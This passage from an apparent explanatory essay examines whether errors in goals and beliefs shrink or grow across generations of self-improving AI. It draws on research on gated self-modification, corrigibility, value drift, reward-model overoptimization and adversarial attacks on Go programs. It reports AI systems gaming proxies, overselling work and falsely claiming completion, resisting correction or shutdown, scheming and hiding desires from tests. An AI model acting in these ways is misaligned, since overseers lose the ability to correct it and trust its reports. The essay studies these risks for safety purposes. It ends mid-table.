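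In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show how a flawed measure can produce a loss that does grow. They consider a program that proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate that accepts any update that raises the score on a timed benchmark. Suppose the initial program solves all 20 tasks but too slowly to score any points, and each update makes it fast on one more task and breaks it on another. After ten updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 20 to 10. The loss grows by one task per round, with no discounting, because the gate checks only whether the timed score went up. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

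### What checking at each step can do

Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent. Other researchers have studied agents whose every modification has to pass a test. The classic design is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data.

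*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes the proposed version, compares it with the current one on fresh samples, and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. A fixed total chance of error is divided among the tests. If the total is 5%, for example, the chance of wrongly accepting a change can be at most 2.5% in the first test, 0.83% in the second, 0.42% in the third, and so on. These limits add up to 5%, so however many tests the system runs, the probability that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%. This is a practical version of the shrinking failure rate that lets a lineage survive indefinitely.

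In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a quick screening test alone accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. With the shared budget, no run accepted one, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% chance of error in every test also accepted no non-improvements in these runs, and it needed fewer evaluations than the shared budget. In another setting, even the quick screening test accepted none.

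Strict tests also reject good changes. One modest improvement that Wu and colleagues analysed had a 29% chance of being accepted with a 5% error limit, but less than a 5% chance with the stricter limit that applies to the tenth test. The guarantee covers only the chosen measure, and it holds only if that measure stays fixed and the system cannot rewrite the test. It therefore would not prevent the decline on the timed benchmark, because every accepted update there does raise the score.

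Moser and colleagues prove that any automatic gate that always reaches a verdict must sometimes accept a non-improvement or reject an improvement. They construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then does badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A time limit on the evaluation blocks this construction, because the program can't finish running the gate before its own time is up. Even with a time limit, the score can still drift away from what people want. The proof also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

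### From chosen policies to trained models

In the formal model, the agent picks its next policy by name and knows what that policy will do. A language model's successor is produced by training, and neither the older model nor the developers know exactly how it will behave. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes its behaviour as it gains experience, but in their terms it follows one policy throughout, because the rule that turns its history into actions stays the same. We can therefore conclude little from the theorems about flaws that pass through training data or a model's judgements. The theorems are most relevant to the design route, but even there a model chooses a training process and not a finished policy.

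A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function keeps that function because, judged by that function, changing it would be a loss. Training instead builds the successor's goals and beliefs anew from data and feedback, so each generation can add new errors or remove old ones. The flat bounds for value and belief errors are therefore no evidence that these errors stay constant across generations of trained models.

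The numbers also don't carry over to language models. The t in the formulas counts an agent's decisions, and a single generation of a language model makes an enormous number of them, so we can't infer the growth per generation from a growth factor of 1.01 per step. The discount factor that a developer uses in training may also have little to do with how far ahead the resulting model plans.

The danger of approving a whole chain of generations based only on its start does carry over. Suppose a developer lets a model redesign the training process and judges the result by how well the next generation performs. A fault that appears only three generations later would have almost no effect on that judgement. Testing the first generation more precisely might not reveal the fault, but testing each new generation by the original standard would catch it when it appeared, provided the test measures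 the right thing.

Later research has mostly changed the set-up of Tětek and colleagues' model instead of extending it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, let the agent change how it learns. In one example, an agent fits curves to data and may switch to a more complicated kind of curve whenever that seems useful. Each switch can improve the fit to the data it has. But if the complexity can increase without limit, the agent may lose the ability to learn tasks it could have learned before, because a flexible enough curve fits any finite set of examples, including the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, for data drawn independently from a fixed source, the general guarantee of learnability still holds if and only if there is a limit on the complexity of everything the agent could reach. They propose requiring every change to improve results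 on separate data by a set margin, and capping complexity according to how much data there is. A world-model error that stays constant in Tětek and colleagues' model could therefore grow if the agent can rewrite the process that produces its beliefs.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces the agent's choice with selection among many AIs that design their own descendants. Long-run success depends on how good an AI's whole line of descendants is at designing successful descendants, not only on the AI's own success. Without further assumptions, fitness can fall towards zero over the generations. It converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed positive chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. However, high fitness does not guarantee that an AI is good for people. If both real usefulness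 and deception help an AI to reproduce, the model predicts that its descendants will evolve both.

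## Errors of value: preserved, corrected or drifting

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. If he is right, a value error that enters a lineage will tend to stay there. The later theorem that a perfect optimiser keeps its utility function makes his argument precise, but people still apply the looser version to systems far messier than a perfect optimiser.

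### Why an agent would keep its goals

The argument starts with an agent that has a goal about the future and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best, which can include rewriting its own software or building a successor. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a faster algorithm helps the agent for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change to its goals makes it work against its present aims for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into burning them. An agent can judge a proposed change to its goals only by the goals it has now, so it sees the change as bad and refuses it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this tendency goal-content integrity and expects it in agents with very different final goals.

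The argument needs several further premises, and each can fail. One is that the agent has definite goals to preserve. Omohundro expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel, so an agent that examines itself has a reason to remove the inconsistency. But consistency does not determine which goals it ends up with. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, and each choice makes a different city the favourite. An agent could therefore change its values while making them consistent.

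The agent must also be able to foresee how a change will affect its goals, and to refuse the change. A language model in training normally cannot refuse, because its developers choose the updates. A model that designs its successor has more influence, but nobody, including its developers, has a reliable method for putting a chosen goal into a trained network.

The last premise is that the agent gains nothing from the change that would outweigh the loss. Omohundro describes an agent that deters its rivals by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting them see it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed. Omohundro considers such cases rare. They may be less rare for AI models, which depend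 on their developers for their continued existence.

If all the premises hold, a value error should persist, but there is no reason to expect it to grow. Suppose a model's makers want it to spend its whole budget on medicine, but it wants to spend 10% on paperclips. It has a reason to reject a successor that would spend nothing on paperclips, and the same kind of reason to reject one that would spend 20%, which it would consider too much. The same pressure keeps the error from being corrected and from growing, so a = 1 and b = 0. A value error can grow only if at least one premise fails.

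### Flaws that an agent has no reason to fix

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named such traits in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), an entry on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. The term covers any property with several possible settings where agents with different settings each want to keep their own. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. A machine that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about people.

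Other flaws should disappear as a self-improving system becomes more capable, even if no one works on them specifically. Yudkowsky's examples are poor understanding of general relativity, losing to people at poker, and crashing at the sight of a picture of a dolphin. Each gets in the way of almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to fix it.

Some world-model errors may persist for the same reason as value errors. An agent that reasons by updating its prior, the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence, will want its successors to start from the same prior or an updated version of it. Suppose the prior makes the agent vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for a small payment. If the agent's probability for the promise shrinks more slowly than the promised benefit grows, the stranger can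 always name a benefit large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The agent sees no mistake in this, because the calculation is correct given its prior. The same applies to flaws in its decision theory, the rule by which it turns goals and beliefs into choices.

A reply on the Arbital page proposes building a system that defers to human judgement on such matters instead of trying to get every setting right in advance. Yudkowsky answers that this may only move the problem into the system's model of people. If the developers have never heard of Pascal's mugging, a system trained to predict what they approve of could learn a simple rule that fits all their judgements so far but fails in that case.

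### The asymmetry argument

A self-modifying agent fixes false beliefs because they obstruct its goals. Yudkowsky makes a parallel claim about training in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that questions about how the world works have more or less a single right answer, while questions about what to pursue have many self-consistent answers. A network with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss (the number that training reduces), and the next update weakens the belief ("reality hits back", in his phrase). Training can remove a wrong goal only if the goal leads to low-scoring behaviour on the training tasks, so it does not correct a goal that fits those tasks but diverges elsewhere.

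Yudkowsky concludes from these premises that once a model's abilities start to carry over to very different situations, they will carry over further than its alignment. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, and for a long time human drives served it well. Then people acquired technology their ancestors lacked, and the same drives led them to use contraception, while their intelligence still worked well enough to land them on the Moon.

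Developers also penalise wrong goals. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within three days. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns goals that look right in every test. But some false beliefs look right in every test too. A model that is wrong about what will happen after its release is not penalised for that during training. Within training alone, the asymmetry between beliefs and goals is therefore a matter of degree. Ordinary text supplies trillions of tests of a model's predictions with almost no extra effort, whereas tests of its goals need judges and carefully chosen situations.

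The difference is greater after training. A false belief eventually makes an agent fail at something it is trying to do, which gives it a reason to look for the fault, but an agent with a wrong goal can succeed at everything it tries and so never have that reason.

Human correction can also introduce value errors, because raters make systematic mistakes, according to MIRI's list. If raters reliably overrate confident answers, the model that best predicts their scores has learned to value confidence. More feedback of the same kind would not remove the error and might well entrench it.

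One objection to the evolutionary evidence is that natural selection cannot inspect the minds it produces or change its tests in response. Yudkowsky anticipated doubts about the comparison and answered that evolution was the only known optimisation process to have produced general intelligence. Capable language models are now a second case, and developers can study them directly. So far they offer some support to both sides. Current systems mostly follow instructions, but *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that they often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mainly on larger and harder tasks. This would be expected if training removes the faults that graders can see, although hard tasks also give a model more opportunities to fail for lack of skill.

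Training may leave models with strange goals, but how much that matters is disputed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that alien drives could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. But he is less worried than Yudkowsky, especially about systems of intermediate capability, which could help make later ones safe.

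### The same error, doing more harm

Goodhart's law helps explain how a constant value error can do more damage in each generation. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy, or measurable stand-in for what people want, may track the real goal well in ordinary conditions but badly in the conditions a strong optimiser creates.

Suppose a company asks a model to improve its website and scores it only on speed. The company actually wants speed multiplied by reliability, because a fast site that is always down is worthless. The model has 12 units of resources to divide between the two, and 4 are idle at the start. Each generation is better than the last at finding resources to move into speed.

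| Stage | Speed (the proxy) | Reliability | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Generation 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Generation 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Generation 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Every generation has the same flaw of giving reliability no weight. Generation 1 still doubles the site's value by using the idle resources, and comes close to the best possible result of 36. A developer who looked only at this generation would conclude that the proxy works. Later generations have no idle resources left, so they can raise the score only by taking from reliability.

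Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. They give conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough drives total utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the agent must be able to free resources by cutting the omitted attributes, and the harm from cutting them must eventually outweigh the gains from the others. The result is a worst case for unlimited optimisation and does not show how soon the decline begins.

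They also study two remedies. The agent can keep the attributes its objective does not mention at their current levels, or people can keep updating the objective as conditions change. Under the first remedy, the model working on the website would stop after using the idle resources. Under the second, the company would notice the falling reliability and add it to the score. Both remedies require someone who can observe what the original objective left out, and the second also requires an agent that accepts the update.

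The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring human preferences throughout training would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the language model simply generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

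R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the model's outputs from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

Larger proxy reward models postponed the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between its proxy score and its gold score was about the same. In these experiments, the damage came from how strongly training optimised the proxy score, and making the language model bigger did not by itself make it worse. This is mildly encouraging for lineages in which the judges improve along with the models they judge. However, the gold model was itself only a model, and a language model that can deceive human raters can raise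 its score in ways this set-up excludes.

Developers still rely on improving the proxy. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training from human feedback, thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He does not expect these measures to be enough for superintelligence.

From outside, this process can look like a change of goals. In the discussion of *Value drift threat models*, one participant notes that as an agent gets smarter, it may seem to care less and less about the intended target, though from its own point of view it is only getting better at what it was already doing. Developers could try to distinguish a changed goal from improved ability by giving the older model more attempts at a task and selecting the highest-scoring one. If the older model's best-scoring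 answers show the newer model's faults, the goal may not have changed.

### Many acceptable steps

Goals can change even if each agent in a chain tries to protect its own. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a variant of the story of Gandhi's pill. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that made him a murderer, but in this version the pill reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1%. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

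Suppose the original Gandhi would stop after five pills. By then his reluctance is down to 95%, and the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill thinks that 90% would be fine. If every version tolerates a further loss of five points, the reluctance reaches zero after twenty rounds of five pills, even though no version accepts a change that it considers large. In the terms used for lineages, the error accumulates with a = 1 and b = 5 points per round.

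The premise of foresight fails here. Each Gandhi judges the next pill by his present values, as Omohundro's argument requires, but he considers only the man he will be after his own five pills and ignores what that man will choose. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would predict the whole chain and refuse the first pill unless it could make sure that the chain stopped. The premise that nothing outweighs a loss of values also fails at every step, because the story depends on a payment large enough to outweigh a small loss.

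Alexander's remedy is a commitment that later versions cannot undo. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The exact number matters less than who chose it, which was the original Gandhi. The equivalent for a lineage of models would be to compare each generation with a fixed standard instead of with its predecessor. Every generation in the chain passes if the limit is a five-point difference from the previous model, but the second round fails if the same limit is measured from the original.

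AI development plausibly has a counterpart to this payment. If a slightly less scrupulous model scores a little better on benchmarks, each generation of developers and model judges may accept the trade. The changes then all go in the same direction, so they add up.

### Drift in agents with many goals

The agents in these arguments have one goal or one scale of reluctance. *Value drift threat models* considers a system that training has left with a thousand "shards of desire", separate drives that become active in different situations. One of them happens to be real concern for people. The system then builds a successor with a somewhat different collection of drives, and the successor does the same.

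Some drives, such as gathering power and building tools, come back in every generation because they are useful for almost any purpose. Concern for people is not useful in this general way. If each successor keeps a drive of this second kind with probability 90%, about 35% of such drives will survive ten generations and 12% will survive twenty, while the generally useful ones all remain. The lineage's values would then shift towards power-seeking even if no generation's values favoured that shift.

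The essay gives several reasons why a model might fail to pass on its values. The drives active when it designs a successor may differ from those that guide its daily work, much as people who enjoy fun tend to leave it out when they write moral philosophy. A few strong drives may dominate the design at the expense of the rest. Some values may depend on a particular way of thinking and disappear when a successor thinks differently. The system may notice the change and consider it moral progress, as people do with the abolition of slavery.

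These scenarios are informal, and nobody has measured such survival rates. They also assume that nothing outside the system pushes it towards caring about people, which is false as long as developers train and test every generation. Omohundro's argument also suggests that the drift should eventually stop. If agents become more consistent as they become more capable, at some point one of them will have goals definite enough to protect. But if its goals had already drifted by then, it would resist having them changed back.

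### Can a flawed system help to correct itself?

These arguments all assume an agent that cares about its own goals. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) considers an agent that instead cares about what its overseer wants. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix any mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. His central claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent will become more corrigible over time.

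An ordinary agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will build successors that share the distortion, while a corrigible agent will try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. Even if the corrigible agent misunderstands those preferences, it can still predict that the overseer would want its understanding to improve. The remaining fault is in effect a world-model error, because it is a mistaken belief about what the overseer wants. Evidence can correct such a mistake, and a more capable agent should be better at using the evidence.

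Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as odd exceptions. Christiano expects them to be typical, since people will want AI systems that let themselves be changed. He also thinks the key predictions are easy, because an agent needs no deep theory of human values to foresee that people don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off button.

Christiano compares a lineage for which corrigibility attracts to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles lead back to the middle. If alignment had to be exact, the lineage would instead be on a balance beam and could fall off at any step. In the recurrence, the pass-on factor is below 1 only within a certain distance of full corrigibility. Suppose an error of up to 10 halves in each generation, a larger error does not shrink at all, and each generation adds 1 unit of fresh error. A lineage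 that starts at 8 goes to 5, then 3.5, and settles near 2. One that starts at 12 goes to 13, then 14, and keeps rising. A single bad generation that adds 10 units instead of 1 can also push a settled lineage from 2 to 11, past the threshold for recovery. Because small errors shrink and large ones do not, Christiano thinks people can treat failures as discrete events and worry less about slight deviations. The same pattern would also give some support to the all-or-nothing premise of the survival argument.

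Some agents may accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term values and think that correction serves them. Christiano warns that if such an agent's values differ slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the agent stops being corrigible. He describes his whole argument as informal and grants that learned corrigibility could fail in situations unlike those in training.

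In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky rejects the idea more fundamentally. He argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because an agent that has been switched off can't fetch the coffee, whatever kind of coffee it was after. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but a system that has really learned arithmetic would abandon it on new ones. The comparison fits an agent that wants coffee and has an added rule about off buttons, but it less clearly fits Christiano's agent, whose only aim is to do what the overseer wants and for which obeying the off button is no exception.

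Max Harms has developed a version of that idea called CAST, or "corrigibility as singular target". The agent's one final goal is to empower a particular person or group, its principal, without manipulating them. Harms expects an almost-corrigible agent to help people make it more corrigible, because it has no separate goal to protect.

Jeremy Gillen objects to both versions in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He thinks the attraction comes from ordinary engineering, in which people find a fault, understand it and design a fix, with the AI's help. That process stops once no visible faults remain. He compares it to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, but preparing for the storm requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers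 have no comparable theory of how a model will change after years of research and self-improvement.

Gillen argues that training makes the problem worse, because the easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. This removes the evidence without showing whether the cause is gone or the model has only learned to pass the test. The AI's own reports cannot reliably settle the question. Like a person, an AI may have a desire that it discovers only when fulfilling it becomes possible, and until then it could sincerely deny having it. Against CAST, Gillen argues that the AI's only reason not to "fix" its successor in its own way is that the principal does not want it to, so it has an incentive to let the principal make convenient mistakes. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this.

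Gillen considers this route nearly certain to fail, but he bases his estimate on imagining designs that pass every test and then go wrong, and he admits that looking for such flaws can lead a person to overestimate them. An AI might also notice a new desire when it first arises and report it in time to help. Gillen answers that a system more capable than human researchers would know how to pass the tests and might not report the desire. That is possible, but it assumes that the AI's honesty fails before it makes the report, and honesty should be among the last things to fail in an agent near the bottom of Christiano's ravine.

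### When the overseer is wrong

Even a perfectly corrigible lineage can inherit errors from the people who correct it. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that overseers may hold a distorted version of the values they would endorse on reflection. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, reward certainty over doubt, or surround themselves with flattering advisers. A corrigible AI would help them pursue these distorted values more effectively. A good outcome therefore requires a second basin of attraction, around human values, so that people's values also improve over time. If that basin exists, Dai argues, it would help other approaches to alignment too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

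The AI in Dai's scenario pursues exactly what its makers want, so the value error is theirs rather than the AI's. Each more capable generation can act on that error to greater effect.

One commenter suggests that the basin may be broad in some directions and narrow in others. A system that looks for flaws in its own reasoning might remove mistakes faster than it makes new ones, if it starts close enough to good reasoning. Another commenter describes people who grow up in a society partly built by AI and then correct that AI using opinions they formed there. As in the pill story, but with a whole society in Gandhi's place, each step could seem reasonable to everyone alive at the time and still lead somewhere that people today would reject. Comparing values with a fixed original standard would stop that drift, but also any moral progress.

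### What it takes to hand over safely

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt asks what would have to be true before people let AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors. He describes a "Basin of Good Deference", which an AI is in if it is aligned, wise and competent enough that the AIs it builds will be more so. Corrigibility alone is not enough. A well-meaning AI with poor judgement could increase capabilities too quickly and hand control to a misaligned successor. Its mistaken understanding of the world would then have led to a flaw in its successor's values.

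Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, and thinks the more likely problem is that developers will have trouble getting into it. He suggests that a reasonable target is an AI whose judgement and safety research match those of the best human experts, and which stays aligned through the equivalent of decades of work. It would have to withstand what he calls memetic drift, in which ideas that arise and spread among the AIs gradually change their goals. He recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because weaker systems are easier to check and less likely to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own aims while appearing aligned.

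Staying in the basin also takes effort. Greenblatt compares the research needed to keep a new system trustworthy with the research needed to make it capable, and calls the ratio a tax. It could be negligible, or it could mean ten times as much work on trustworthiness as on capability. If the tax is large, the pass-on factor depends partly on how much of this work developers can do. The same lineage might correct its errors when its developers have time and accumulate them when a competitor is a month behind.

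Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs will manage the risks above 90% given a good starting point, even with a lead over competitors of only about a month. The figure is a judgement that no experiment supports. It also assumes that the first AIs are not schemers, which he says accounts for a large fraction of the difficulty. Christiano is more guarded now than in his 2017 essay. Patel reports that he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. Unless people can check that solution, its quality will depend on whether the AIs that produce it already want to be corrected.

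## Errors in the world model, and what self-play shows

The argument that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals assumes that a model will encounter evidence against its false beliefs, but some false beliefs are never tested. A taxi driver who thinks a closed bridge is open will discover the mistake on the next trip across the river, while one who thinks an open bridge is closed will avoid it and may go on believing this for years.

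Experience corrects a false belief only under three conditions. First, the system must do something that tests the belief, which the driver who avoids the bridge never does. Second, the system must not be able to set the outcome of the test. A driver who misjudges how long a route takes will learn nothing from a logbook filled with estimates instead of clock times. Third, the system must be able to represent the truth. If a map can mark bridges only as open or closed, no number of trips will make it right about a bridge that floods at high tide.

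Self-play in board games shows most clearly whether these conditions hold. The rules determine the result of each game exactly, and each version of the program learns from games that it or earlier versions played, so a single training run resembles a long series of model generations.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI lab DeepMind, became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.

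Before each move, the program searches 1,600 lines of play. At each step of a line, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average value in the search so far. U is proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it, so U favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has visited less often. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that estimate into Q for every move along the line. After the search, each move's share of the visits determines its new probability. These new probabilities, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities, p.

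The program chooses its moves from π and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the other term pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

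Search errors shrink in this loop because each network starts roughly where the previous searches finished. Suppose a search halves the network's rate of bad moves, and imperfect imitation adds back one bad move in a thousand. Then a = 0.5 and b = 0.001, and the rate levels off at two in a thousand. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which shows how much search can add. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

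Search could not correct the network's errors without the game results. It averages the network's own estimates, so if those were wrong for a whole class of positions, a longer search might only reinforce the mistake. The results of finished games correct the estimates because they come from outside the network.

Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play also corrected some of its early errors. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. It later replaced that move with sequences that professionals use, and eventually with one that was new to them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within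 24 hours.

Even in self-play, the system could sometimes set the outcome. AlphaGo Zero resigned a game if its search rated the position as bad enough. If the search wrongly rated a kind of position as lost, the program would resign, record a loss, and train the network on that loss as evidence that the position was bad. Designers can limit this by making the program play some of these games to the end. Language models that set and grade their own problems have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

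### Strategies that go in circles

Self-play also assumes that a version that beats the last one is better overall. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) worked out when this is true in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, where a positive value means v wins. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a transitive game, an agent that beats the latest version has a higher rating, so it also beats every version the latest one had surpassed. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this general type is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

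Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. An agent that prefers rock gives way to one that prefers paper, then scissors, then rock again (DeepMind, 2019). Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first.

Most games reward both general skill and a style that counters the opponent's, so a new version can be more skilled than all earlier ones and still lose to some of them. Suppose there are three styles, each beating one of the others as in rock-paper-scissors, and the better style is worth ten points. Each version gains one point of skill over the last and switches to the style that beats its predecessor's. It then beats its predecessor by 11 points but loses by 8 to the version before that. It also loses to the versions from five and eight generations back, and beats all the others. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would see uninterrupted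 progress.

DeepMind met this problem with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against a mixture of all past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues extended this idea to a league of different kinds of agent. The main agents play against themselves and the league's past players, especially those that beat them most often. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and search for their weaknesses. League exploiters search for weaknesses that run through the whole league. The exploiters need not be good all-round players, and the system resets them from time to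 time so that they try something new.

The league created almost 900 players over 44 days of training, and AlphaStar ended up ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the least exploitable mixture of all players at each stage. This mixture gave little weight to old versions, which suggests that the league was neither cycling nor forgetting much. In their comparisons, plain self-play also produced strong agents, but they did worse against their own past versions.

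The league still depended on human games to cover the range of strategies. An agent that has mastered ground units will at first use aircraft badly and lose, so it learns that aircraft are a poor choice. Using them well takes a precise sequence of decisions over thousands of steps, and random exploration almost never finds such a sequence. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained every agent to imitate human players and penalised it for straying too far from their play. They did not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals and made them much better at finding weaknesses, so the original league had probably missed some.

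### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make cycles mainly a problem for beginners. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but human amateurs can beat the attacker.

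The attacker started from random weights and trained by playing frozen copies of KataGo, with weaker versions before stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which found a deeper flaw. This attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its stones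 but does not detect the danger. It typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far beyond human strength. More search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help, including a win after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People have since used the same attack to beat other leading Go programs.

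KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself, but these probably didn't correct the mistake because its opponent shared it. When both copies evaluate the ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack or defend it. The rules score each game correctly, but the ring survives in the games the copies play, so the results support the false evaluation.

Self-play includes some random exploration, which can uncover a single surprising move but is far less likely to uncover a plan. If an attack needs 20 moves in a row and the program chooses each one with probability 5%, it will play the whole sequence about once in 10²⁶ attempts. The trained attacker could build the plan gradually because its opponent kept making the same mistake.

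The weakness also persisted through a long stretch of ordinary training in which KataGo became a far better player. When the networks played without search, the attack that beat the latest one also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training. It did not work well against a much earlier network, which had different weaknesses.

### Attempts to remove it

Once researchers know about an attack, they can add it to self-play training. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share. This training was enough to defeat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The table shows how often ring attacks won, but the rates are not directly comparable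 because the programs differ in strength and the attackers in training.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
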